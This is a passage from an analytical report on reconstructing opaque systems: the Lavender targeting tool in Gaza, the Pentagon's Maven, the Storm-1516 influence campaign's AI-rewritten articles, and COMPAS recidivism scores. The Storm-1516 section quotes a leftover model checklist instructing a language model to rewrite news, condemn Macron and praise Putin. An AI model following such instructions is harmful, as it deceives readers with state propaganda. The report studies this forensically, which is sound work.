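A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" then alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house, and the air force bombed the house. Two officers said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

### The army's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and that officers assess the expected harm to civilians for each target.

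Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, gave a year earlier, in 2023. He described a tool that detects "dangerous people". His slides, which Abraham obtained, show the tool rating other Palestinians by their similarity to known militants, and he said that the army had used it in Gaza in May 2021. He did not call the tool Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions.

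Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the tool in the lecture is either Lavender or a relative built on the same technology. It identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain some people with the label "militant" and many people with no label at all. The second group consists mostly of civilians but also includes militants whom the army does not know about, so the program never sees a confirmed civilian. In the simplest version of the method, the people with labels are a random sample of all militants. Then

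P(labelled | x) = c × P(militant | x),

where x is what the army knows about a person and c is the share of all militants who have a label. The program can learn the left-hand side from the data, but it needs c to turn the result into the probability that someone is a militant. Without a good estimate of c, a rating of 80 need not mean an 80% chance, even if the program ranks people in the right order. The assumption of a random sample also looks doubtful here. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the known militants were probably more senior than the people Lavender was supposed to find.

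Lavender's inputs are even less certain. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine" and lists suspicious characteristics such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Human Rights Watch uses the book as a guide but says that nobody can fully know Lavender's inputs without access to the system.

Outsiders disagree about what kind of model Lavender is. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) describes a simpler tool, in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds everyone who has them. He thinks the officers and the army largely agree about what Lavender does but disagree about how the army used it, with the army describing the procedure officers should follow and the officers describing what happened. He also notes that the army did not explicitly deny the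 20-second reviews. This is only weak evidence that they happened, since the army did say that its directives require an independent examination.

### Sorting the testimony

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A tool rates people in Gaza by their likeness to known militants | Six officers; lecture and slides from Unit 8200 | Attested by several sources, though the army denies predicting who is a militant |
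| It marked about 37,000 people at its peak | Four officers | Attested by several sources, though the army denies having a kill list |
| A manual check found it 90% accurate | Abraham's "sources", number not given | Apparently attested by several sources |
| Officers checked only that a junior target was male | Several officers | Disputed by the army |
| A review took about 20 seconds | B. | Attested by one source, and disputed |
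| The training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives | One person who worked with the data science team | Attested by one source |
| Strikes on junior militants ended after a week or two | An officer called E. | Disputed by another officer's account |
| Full list of inputs, thresholds, exact sample size | None | Unknown |

Agreement among sources is weaker evidence if they depend on one another. The four officers who gave the figure of 37,000 may all have heard it from the same colleague or seen it on the same screen. The Guardian's report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott, objected that readers cannot tell whether unnamed sources are unbiased or how much they personally know. The objection is fair, but the officers also incriminated themselves,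 so they are less likely to have simply made up their accounts.

The officers contradict one another about the timing. E. said that the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale after a week or two. But the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender about two weeks in, and another officer said that the tracking list did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, the army adopted the procedure at about the time it stopped needing it. The officers worked in different places and may each have described only what they saw, but their contradictory accounts leave it unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

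One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six government and police systems using public sources, states more generally that analysts spent only 20 seconds on each target. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call reports that officers had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

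Some writers have tried to test the claim against the pace of the bombing. Elliott calculates from the army's own announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would give each about 17 minutes per target. However, these strikes came more than a week before the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender, so they are evidence of general haste but not of how officers handled Lavender's list.

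*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by Noah Sylvia of the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the large number of targets makes thorough human analysis less likely. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in just over two weeks. The army's targeting directorate has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to an earlier RUSI article in which Sylvia doubted that the army would give an AI system so much autonomy. A proper review was probably feasible, so the number of targets alone does not prove that officers skipped it.

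The quality of the review matters for the moral and legal arguments about Lavender. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. That argument depends on the reviews being as shallow as the officers said. An analysis discussed in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) finds that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

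### What "90% accurate" can mean

Abraham reports that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. This could mean that it wrongly marked 10% of all civilians, or that 10% of the people it marked were civilians. When a system screens a whole population, the first reading implies far more wrongly marked civilians than the second.

Let N be the number of people the system scores and M the number of militants among them. Let s be the share of militants whom it marks, and f the share of non-militants whom it marks, known as the false-positive rate. Then

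people marked = sM + f(N − M).

The share of marked people who really are militants, known as the precision, is

precision = sM / (sM + f(N − M)).

This is Bayes' theorem written with head counts. If militants are rare, N − M is so large that even a small f produces many wrongly marked people.

If Lavender had wrongly marked 10% of the civilians among Gaza's 2.3 million people, it would have marked more than 200,000 civilians, unless Gaza had over 300,000 militants. Even if it had scored only adult men, who make up roughly a quarter of the population, it would have wrongly marked about 50,000. Both numbers exceed the total of 37,000 people marked. The 10% is therefore much more likely to be the share of marked people who were not militants. The reported check supports this reading, because staff drew their sample from people the system had already selected.

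On this reading, about 33,300 of the 37,000 were correct and 3,700 were wrong, which gives a false-positive rate of about 0.16% (3,700 / 2.27 million). Lavender could therefore classify more than 99.8% of civilians correctly and still wrongly list thousands.

Such a low rate is also sensitive to the threshold. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that monitors 1,000 yes-or-no indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, so an innocent person matches five on average. If the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches, it flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. By the same formula, lowering the threshold to 12 gives about 5,450 false alerts, 24 times as many. Nobody knows whether Lavender works like this, and Pollanen's calculation assumes the matches are independent. But B. said officers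 attacked at a lower threshold on days when they had run out of targets, so the number of people wrongly marked could have grown much faster than the list.

Abraham gives the sample size only as "several hundred". For a random sample of n people with a measured precision p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If the sample size was 300, the standard error was 1.7 percentage points and the 95% margin of error was about 3.4 points; at 500, the margin was about 2.6 points. With the smaller sample, the number of wrong marks among 37,000 people would be between about 2,400 and 5,000.

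Sampling error is probably the smallest problem with this figure. Staff checked accuracy at one threshold, but the 37,000 names may have come from another. People just below a threshold are normally less certain cases than those above it. As a hypothetical example, suppose Lavender had marked 20,000 people at the time of the check and was right about 90% of them. If a lower threshold later added 17,000 people, of whom 60% were militants, precision would fall to 76% and the number of people wrongly marked would rise from 2,000 to 8,800.

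The staff also had to decide what counted as a correct mark. Abraham says they measured "affiliation with Hamas", which governed Gaza and employed many people who did not fight. If they used the same loose definition reportedly used in the training data, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as correct.

The check concerned whether Lavender had identified the right people, not whether the army bombed them. B. said most mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Lavender could then be right about the militant while the army bombed the wrong person's home.

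### Maven as its makers show it

Public information about Maven comes largely from people who want it to succeed. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces. Google left it in 2018 after protests by employees, and Palantir became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes the resulting software using official video demonstrations, interviews, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

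In the demonstrations, computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. The user selects a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. In 2024, the version used by the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources. Maven also includes language models that can answer questions about uploaded documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

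Maven's size is fairly well documented. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five military commands. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir said the number was doubling every six months. At that pace, it would have had about 127,000 by September 2026, when a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so Palantir's claim seems roughly right. The Pentagon's AI chief said the same month that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

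Maven's performance is much less certain. CSIS quotes an assessment that a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. But the corps did this in exercises, without a real enemy hiding from it or shooting at it. Manson's book also reports that language models increased targeting speed fivefold, but that figure comes from a single anonymous official and deserves no more confidence than B.'s figure of 20 seconds.

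CSIS also reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. That is about 42 an hour, slightly more than the Israeli rate at the start of the war in Gaza. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target, since planners may have prepared many of them months earlier. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rates to support this. Outsiders can see in a demonstration that a user can reject a wrong yellow box, but not how often the boxes are wrong or how often a tired user notices.

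### What a replica would need

Nobody appears to have published a working replica of either system. Sania and colleagues found that the public record on the systems they compared was thinnest on design and testing. That is the information most needed to build a replica.

Researchers would need Lavender's list of inputs and either the model file or the labelled training records to score an invented person the way Lavender would. They would also need records on Gaza's population and the threshold on each date to estimate how many people it marked in each group, and logs of what officers approved and rejected to find out whom the army attacked as a result. The public has the lecture, the book and the testimony, which a programmer could use to train a positive-unlabelled model on an invented population. The programmer could then add civil defence workers to the labelled group to see whether more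 civilians get high scores. The direction of the effect might well be informative, but its size would depend on the invented data. Lavender may have changed or gone out of use since 2024. Sania and colleagues report an allegation that the army has stopped using it, but they found no confirmation.

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data accidentally exposed in the source code of the Israeli army's evacuation website. For each of 620 blocks of Gaza, the data included population figures, the number of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. Human Rights Watch dated the data to about mid-November 2023 by mapping the Israeli troop positions in it. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. The data probably belongs to a system for monitoring evacuations, so it would not help to reconstruct Lavender, but it lets outsiders criticise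 the quality of the army's information without relying on a witness.

Maven's interface would be easier to imitate, because the videos show each step. A researcher could connect a public object-detection model to a map and write a rule that ranks aircraft by distance and fuel. The result would look like Maven, but its errors would be different. Measuring Maven's errors would require its detection models, its ranking rule and a set of images with known answers. Maven's language model can also change. Maven had relied on Anthropic's Claude, but in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over the terms of use. Anthropic is challenging the order in court.

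### Testing the human check with a stand-in task

Even without access to the software, researchers can study how people respond to a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on such advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

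| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong recommendation, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting a correct recommendation, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones mainly because they exclude trials with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

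Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though the study cannot prove it. Skill at the task may also explain it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Also, the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

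The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets in five easier rounds should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper reports 516, nearly all of them. The 44.4% therefore seems to include many cadets who already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. If so, the figure is a poor measure of distrust of AI.

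The experiment is closest to the step in Maven where a user confirms or corrects a label on an image. But participants made up their own minds before they saw the advice, while a Maven user sees the yellow box first. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate, so users of an accurate system may be less alert than the cadets were. The experiment did not test what happens when the machine misses something and gives no warning.

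The results transfer poorly to Lavender. If officers had accepted wrong marks as rarely as the cadets accepted wrong advice, they would have approved only about 300 of the estimated 3,700. But the officers said they checked only whether the target was a man, and even a careful officer could not catch a wrong mark on a man that way. On their account, the procedure failed, rather than officers trusting a machine too much. B. also described superiors shouting for more targets, whereas the cadets answered a 12-minute survey for a little course credit.

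Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of ordering people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. An experiment closer to Lavender would show participants the machine's answer first, make that answer right nine times out of ten, and tell some participants to approve nearly everything.

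## An AI propaganda operation traced from its published articles

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tried to work out from the text alone how the Russian influence campaign Storm-1516 made its articles. Researchers who study the campaign have thousands of these articles, but could not see or query the software that produced them. The journalists who investigated Lavender had none of its output, though they could question people who had used it. Researchers have queried clinical prediction models and trained surrogates on the answers, but those studying Storm-1516 could not choose the software's inputs and did not know what they had been.

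### The campaign and its articles

Storm-1516 has been active since at least August 2023 and mainly tries to discredit Ukraine's government. The French security secretariat SGDSN, whose agency VIGINUM monitors foreign interference online, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations in a 2025 report. Many begin with a staged or faked video containing an accusation, for example that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, owns two yachts worth $75 million. Influencers and fake news sites then spread the story.

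The fake sites form a network called CopyCop. According to SGDSN, John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia, registers and maintains them. The sites mostly publish press articles reworded by AI, which makes them look like ordinary local news sites. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) was an early description of this practice by a security company. The company's follow-up, *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), counted at least 141 new sites that posed as French media.

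Icard and colleagues used these published reports to find the French sites and collected 2,646 articles from 84 of them, dated between December 2024 and December 2025. The sites were already going offline as the reports exposed them, so the team saved whatever it could still reach, and the articles are not a random sample of what the campaign published. For comparison, the team used 2,385 articles on similar subjects that journalists wrote during the same period for 12 publications of the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

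The paper lists the longest propaganda article in its collection as 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but the one article it reprints in full has more than 700 words in English translation. Either the length figures are wrong or the team analysed shortened versions of some articles. This could affect some of the results, such as the finding that articles become more negative towards the end.

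### Instructions left in the text

When a language model rewrites an article, it sometimes adds a remark to the person who asked, such as a note on what it changed. If nobody reads the output before publication, the remark appears on the website. Icard and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3.6, to search every article for passages that looked like such remarks and sort the articles containing them into three groups.

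Qwen flagged 238 articles, or 9%, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained comments on the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention France's president, Emmanuel Macron. Another 81 included an identity that a prompt had apparently assigned, usually that of an "expert with over 30 years of experience". Most of these 81 came from a single site. The remaining 42 were French articles with fragments of English.

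Some of these traces are weaker evidence than others, since human writers also boast about their experience. One of the paper's examples of leftover English is an invitation to subscribe and "get the latest posts sent to your email". Icard and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on a phrase from its training, but this is also the standard wording of a newsletter box in WordPress, the publishing software that CopyCop's sites generally use. The researchers may have copied the box along with the article.

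The error rate of Qwen's labels is unknown. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the labels with those of human readers, and they describe their counts as approximate. They could have roughly estimated the false positive rate by running Qwen on the 2,385 press articles, which should contain no leftover instructions, but they report no such test.

False alarms would affect the number of sites more than the number of articles. Suppose Qwen wrongly flags a share e of clean articles. The chance that it flags at least one article on a clean site with n articles is

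1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If the false-alarm rate e is 2%, false alarms would account for only about 50 of the 238 flagged articles. But the median site has 25 articles, and a site of that size with no real cases would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The count of 50 sites could therefore be much too high even if most of the flagged articles are real cases.

The most informative trace can be read directly, so it does not depend on Qwen's accuracy. An article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell opens with a model-written "Instructions Checklist" in English that reports on ten tasks. The model had to extract the source article, rewrite it in French so that it was different but kept its essence, and leave out other media. It also had to condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, praise Vladimir Putin, focus on French economic problems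 if the source mentioned them, and not write about people missing from the source.

The checklist is good evidence of what the model was told to do, but it is not the prompt. One item reads "Condemn Macron/Mercredi", and since *mercredi* is French for Wednesday, the model had probably garbled something. The checklist is also a poor guide to what the model wrote. According to the checklist, the article condemns Macron with the words "we firmly oppose", but in the article those words are about conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears. The article does praise Putin, including his "clear-sighted and objective vision".

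### Looking for the instructions in the other articles

Icard and colleagues say the 115 comments confirm that the operators applied a fixed set of instructions throughout the collection. However, they show the full list for only one article and do not report how many of the other comments refer to the same ten tasks. They also argue that the collection as a whole has the features those instructions would produce.

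| Instruction | Measure | Press | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract and reword the source | Articles that share over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | Nearly 10% |
| Leave out other media | Average share of sentences with a quotation | 32% | 11% |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership | Subjectivity score, from a list of subjective words | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Same | Objectivity score, from names, numbers and similar details | 0.74 | 0.55 |
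| Focus on French economic problems | Negative tone | Lower and steady | Higher, and rising towards the end |
| Praise Putin | Not measured | – | – |
| Add no new people | Not measured | – | – |

Most of these measures are only loosely related to the instructions. A writer can leave out the names of newspapers and still quote politicians and witnesses. Copying explains the repeated sentences at least as well as AI does, since a language model that rewrites an article twice will usually word it differently each time. Recorded Future found CopyCop sites that mirrored one another, and SGDSN describes false stories that appeared on more than a hundred of the network's domains at once.

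Propaganda may also have these features whether a person or an AI writes it. In earlier work cited by Icard and colleagues, only 35% of 100 articles from another propaganda campaign had adequate sources, compared with 80% of mainstream articles. Icard and colleagues accept that their own comparison mixes the effects of AI with those of propaganda. A better comparison would use articles from the same operators before and after they adopted AI, which exist for DCWeekly, an early CopyCop site. A study of nearly 23,000 DCWeekly articles, led by Morgan Wack of Clemson University and described in ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, found that output doubled after the site adopted AI.

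One sentence from the French collection may be more persuasive than the averages. It blames Macron's government for worsening the economic crisis by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles, as one would expect from a model that has to condemn Macron and mention the economy whatever the article is about. Icard and colleagues could have tested this properly by counting how often articles on unrelated subjects criticise Macron or praise Putin.

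### Which model wrote the articles

Recorded Future had already suggested that CopyCop used Llama 3, a family of language models that Meta lets anyone download. Icard and colleagues tested this with a method called RAIDAR, which assumes that a language model asked to improve a text will change AI-written text less than human-written text. They gave each article to seven models, with seven requests such as "Polish this text in French". The similarity between the original t and the rewrite t′ is

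similarity = 1 − d(t, t′) / max(|t|, |t′|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and |t| is the length of t. If the longer version has 1,000 characters and the texts are 300 changes apart, the similarity is 0.7.

Three of the models were the Llama versions that Recorded Future suspected, and all three changed the propaganda less than the press articles, as the team had predicted. The other four were controls that nobody suspected. Gemma changed the propaganda more than the press articles, and Qwen (an older version than the one that did the labelling) showed no significant difference. But Mistral and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral, also changed the propaganda less than the press articles, and Mistral showed the largest difference of the seven models.

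Icard and colleagues conclude that the campaign used Llama models and perhaps Mistral models too. The test alone gives little reason to prefer Llama, because RAIDAR assumes that models make fewer changes to AI text in general, so a Llama model might also make fewer changes to text another model had written. The differences were also small. Whether an article was propaganda or press accounted for only about 2% of the variation between articles in average similarity, and with some 5,000 articles even a slight difference is statistically significant. Article length may explain some of the difference. The press articles had a median of 18 sentences and the propaganda 14, so a model that tends to condense longer texts would change the press articles more.

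Researchers could check the method by having each of the seven models rewrite the same French press articles and seeing whether the test picks out the right model. Distill-and-Compare includes a similar check, in which the surrogates were first tried on scores with known formulas. Icard and colleagues report no such trial, so nobody knows how often their test would pick the wrong model.

The better evidence for Llama comes from outside the French articles. Dougan spoke of an uncensored version of Llama at a round table in Moscow in January 2025. A French television interview showed a script on his screen that used Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. An article on an American CopyCop site also contained model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff Recorded Future gives for Llama. Recorded Future then named two uncensored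 versions as likely candidates because they were the most popular, which is little better than a guess.

### Other ways to produce the same articles

The leftover text shows that a language model processed at least some of the articles, and that in at least one case it received an existing article together with political instructions. Nobody can have checked that article properly before it went online, because the published version still has the checklist at the top.

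Many pipelines would fit this evidence. The operators could have put all ten instructions into one prompt, or had one model write the article and another check it against the list. Someone could have pasted articles into a chat window by hand, but a script is more likely because leftover text on the American sites mentions a request to format the answer as JSON, which is meant for programs to read. The site with most of the supposed experts may have had its own prompt. The operators could also have changed models during the year, in which case Llama and Mistral could both be correct.

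The origin of the other 91% of the articles, in which Qwen found no trace, is even less certain. Icard and colleagues point out that the absence of traces does not prove that a person wrote an article, but it is not evidence of AI either. Some texts on the network came from elsewhere. SGDSN reports that the Foundation to Battle Injustice, created by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, published some of its "investigations" there.

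Icard and colleagues did not identify any source articles or rerun the instructions, so they have no figure for how well regenerated text matches the originals. Their similarity scores compare published articles with new rewrites of those articles, so the scores do not measure the fidelity of a replica. It might be possible to build a replica, at least for the Epstein article. Its checklist names Le Point, Britannica, Green Matters and Qactus as outlets that the model removed. Researchers could search for an article that mentions all four, give it to each candidate model with the ten instructions, and see which result is closest to the published text. Even a close match would not rule out a different prompt that produces similar articles.

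### Who ran the operation

Knowing the pipeline does little to identify its operators, because anyone can download Llama or Mistral and tell it to praise Putin. Icard and colleagues did not try to identify the operators, and relied on reports from SGDSN and Recorded Future to decide which sites belonged to the campaign. If one of those reports had included an unrelated site, that site's articles would have been in the collection too.

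Those reports link the sites through technical records and other evidence. For example, SGDSN found one French site at the same IP address as at least eleven others connected to Dougan. SGDSN could not confirm that the Russian military intelligence service, the GRU, or the officer whom others had named as coordinator took a direct part. But according to the U.S. Treasury's December 2024 press release, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the GRU helped pay for a server with generative AI tools and for at least 100 websites, and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, built the server.

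In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation*, reports for the German newsroom CORRECTIV that the data confirm the think tank financed Dougan. They include payment records for his fake websites from 2022 and 2023, sent by a man whom earlier media reports had linked to the GRU. The records are much more direct evidence of who was behind the sites than anything in the articles, although the payments predate the start of the French collection.

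Researchers could also use the hacked data to check the study's reconstruction. According to Bernhard (2026), in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront*, the data include a simulation of the program Dougan developed to spread articles in bulk with AI. If the simulation preserves the original prompts and model settings, researchers could compare them with the ten-point checklist and the Llama attribution. They would first have to find out who made the simulation, how faithful it is and which period it represents. CORRECTIV's source said the data were incomplete. The newsroom checked samples against other information where it could, and one person confirmed having sent Dougan an email found in the data. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with the study yet.

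## COMPAS: a secret recidivism score modelled from court records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant or prisoner will commit another crime. American authorities use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret, but outsiders have thousands of real scores and much of the criminal history behind them. They can therefore compare outputs with at least some inputs, whereas the researchers who studied Storm-1516 had only outputs.

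The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions, whose answers feed into 43 scales, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a jail in New Mexico. Most of the questions do not affect the risk of reoffending that COMPAS calculates, and Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* describes these as "needs factors", which concern the help a person may need. The software calculates one score for any new crime (the general score) and another for violent crime. Each begins as a raw score, which can be negative, and the software converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

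### ProPublica's records and its claim about race

In 2016, ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the county sheriff released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 after a public records request. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

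The main finding was that the score's errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. Northpointe objected that a given score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Of the defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that this was a different measure from the one it had reported. Both sets of figures can be correct, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, and an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both measures when reoffending rates differ between groups.

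*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, 2016) rejected ProPublica's finding of bias, attributing it to faulty statistics. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a processing error in the two-year data, so the exact rates are not reliable.

ProPublica also made a claim about what drives the scores. Its reporters fitted a logistic regression, in effect a surrogate for COMPAS, to data on 6,172 defendants. They used age, race, gender, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending to predict who got a medium or high score. They concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than otherwise similar white defendants to get such a score, and 77% more likely to get a medium or high violent score.

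The 45% applies to only one kind of defendant. The regression adds 0.477 to the log-odds of a medium or high score for a Black defendant. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, this raises the probability of such a score from 17.9% to 25.9%, a 45% increase. If the same man had five prior offences and a later arrest, the probability would rise from 62% to 73%, a 17% increase.

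Equivant states in *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* that race is not part of the assessment. If so, any effect of race must come through other inputs, only some of which the regression included.

### Reading the effect of age from the lowest scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) suspected that ProPublica had mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race, as they explain in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. ProPublica's regression put people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so it treated an 18-year-old like a 24-year-old. To check whether this mattered, they tried to work out how COMPAS uses age.

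They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which contains this formula (with the weights numbered here for clarity):

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

The guide does not give the weights. The last three inputs are subscales that each combine several answers or records, and Northpointe has not published how. Rudin and colleagues added probation records to ProPublica's data but still lacked many of these items.

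| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items the researchers had |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |
| Vocational and educational problems | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |

Apart from the two age inputs, the researchers had 11 of the 26 items used for the violent score and only 4 of the 26 used for the general score. An ordinary regression on such incomplete data can be misleading, because it will attribute to age the effect of any missing item that is correlated with age.

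The researchers worked around the missing items by looking at people for whom those items should add nothing to the score. They assumed that COMPAS adds up separate contributions from its inputs, and that problems such as past violence can only raise the score. They also assumed that, at most ages, the data include at least one person who has the lowest possible value on every subscale and was first arrested at their current age. That person should have the lowest possible score for that age. The lower edge of the points on a plot of raw score against age should therefore show the contribution of age alone.

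This edge was curved for both scores. If the formula in the guide were exact, it would be a straight line: age and age at first arrest are the same for the people on it, so each extra year would lower the score by w₁ + w₂. Rudin and colleagues removed a few people whose scores fell clearly below the edge, probably because their recorded ages were wrong. They then fitted connected straight lines to the lowest scores among people with no known criminal history. The result for the violent score was as follows.

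| Age | Contribution to the raw violent score |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.77 | 1.815 − 0.205 × age |
| 21.77 to 34.51 | −1.114 − 0.070 × age |
| 34.51 to 47.91 | −2.151 − 0.040 × age |
| Over 47.91 | −2.865 − 0.026 × age |

An extra year lowers the score about eight times as much at 20 as it does at 60.

The next step was to subtract this contribution from each person's score. For example, two defendants aged 20 and 40 could both have a raw violent score of −2.0. At 20, the age contribution is 1.815 − 0.205 × 20 = −2.285, which leaves a remainder of −2.0 − (−2.285) = 0.285. At 40, it is −2.151 − 0.040 × 40 = −3.751, which leaves 1.751. Factors other than age, such as past violence or trouble finding work, must therefore have added much more to the older defendant's score.

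The exact shape of the curve is less certain than it appears, because for the violent score it rests on 92 people, or roughly two for each year of age. The researchers also could not check whether these people had the lowest values on the vocational and educational subscale. If hardly any 18-year-olds have a job or qualifications, the lowest scores at 18 would include some points for lacking them, and the curve would be too steep among the youngest defendants.

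### What was left after removing age

Rudin and colleagues tried to explain the remainders with criminal history. They found no clear relationship between the general score's remainders and either the number of prior charges or the items of the criminal involvement subscale. The violent score's remainders had a clear lower edge when plotted against past violence, and they subtracted that contribution too. But this made little difference to how well their models could predict what was left, so they concluded that both scores depend only weakly on criminal history.

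To test whether race helped predict the remainders, they trained four kinds of model on the criminal history items, first without race and then with it. They measured the typical size of the errors by the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and true value.

| Model predicting the violent remainder | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
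| Linear model | 0.472 | 0.464 |
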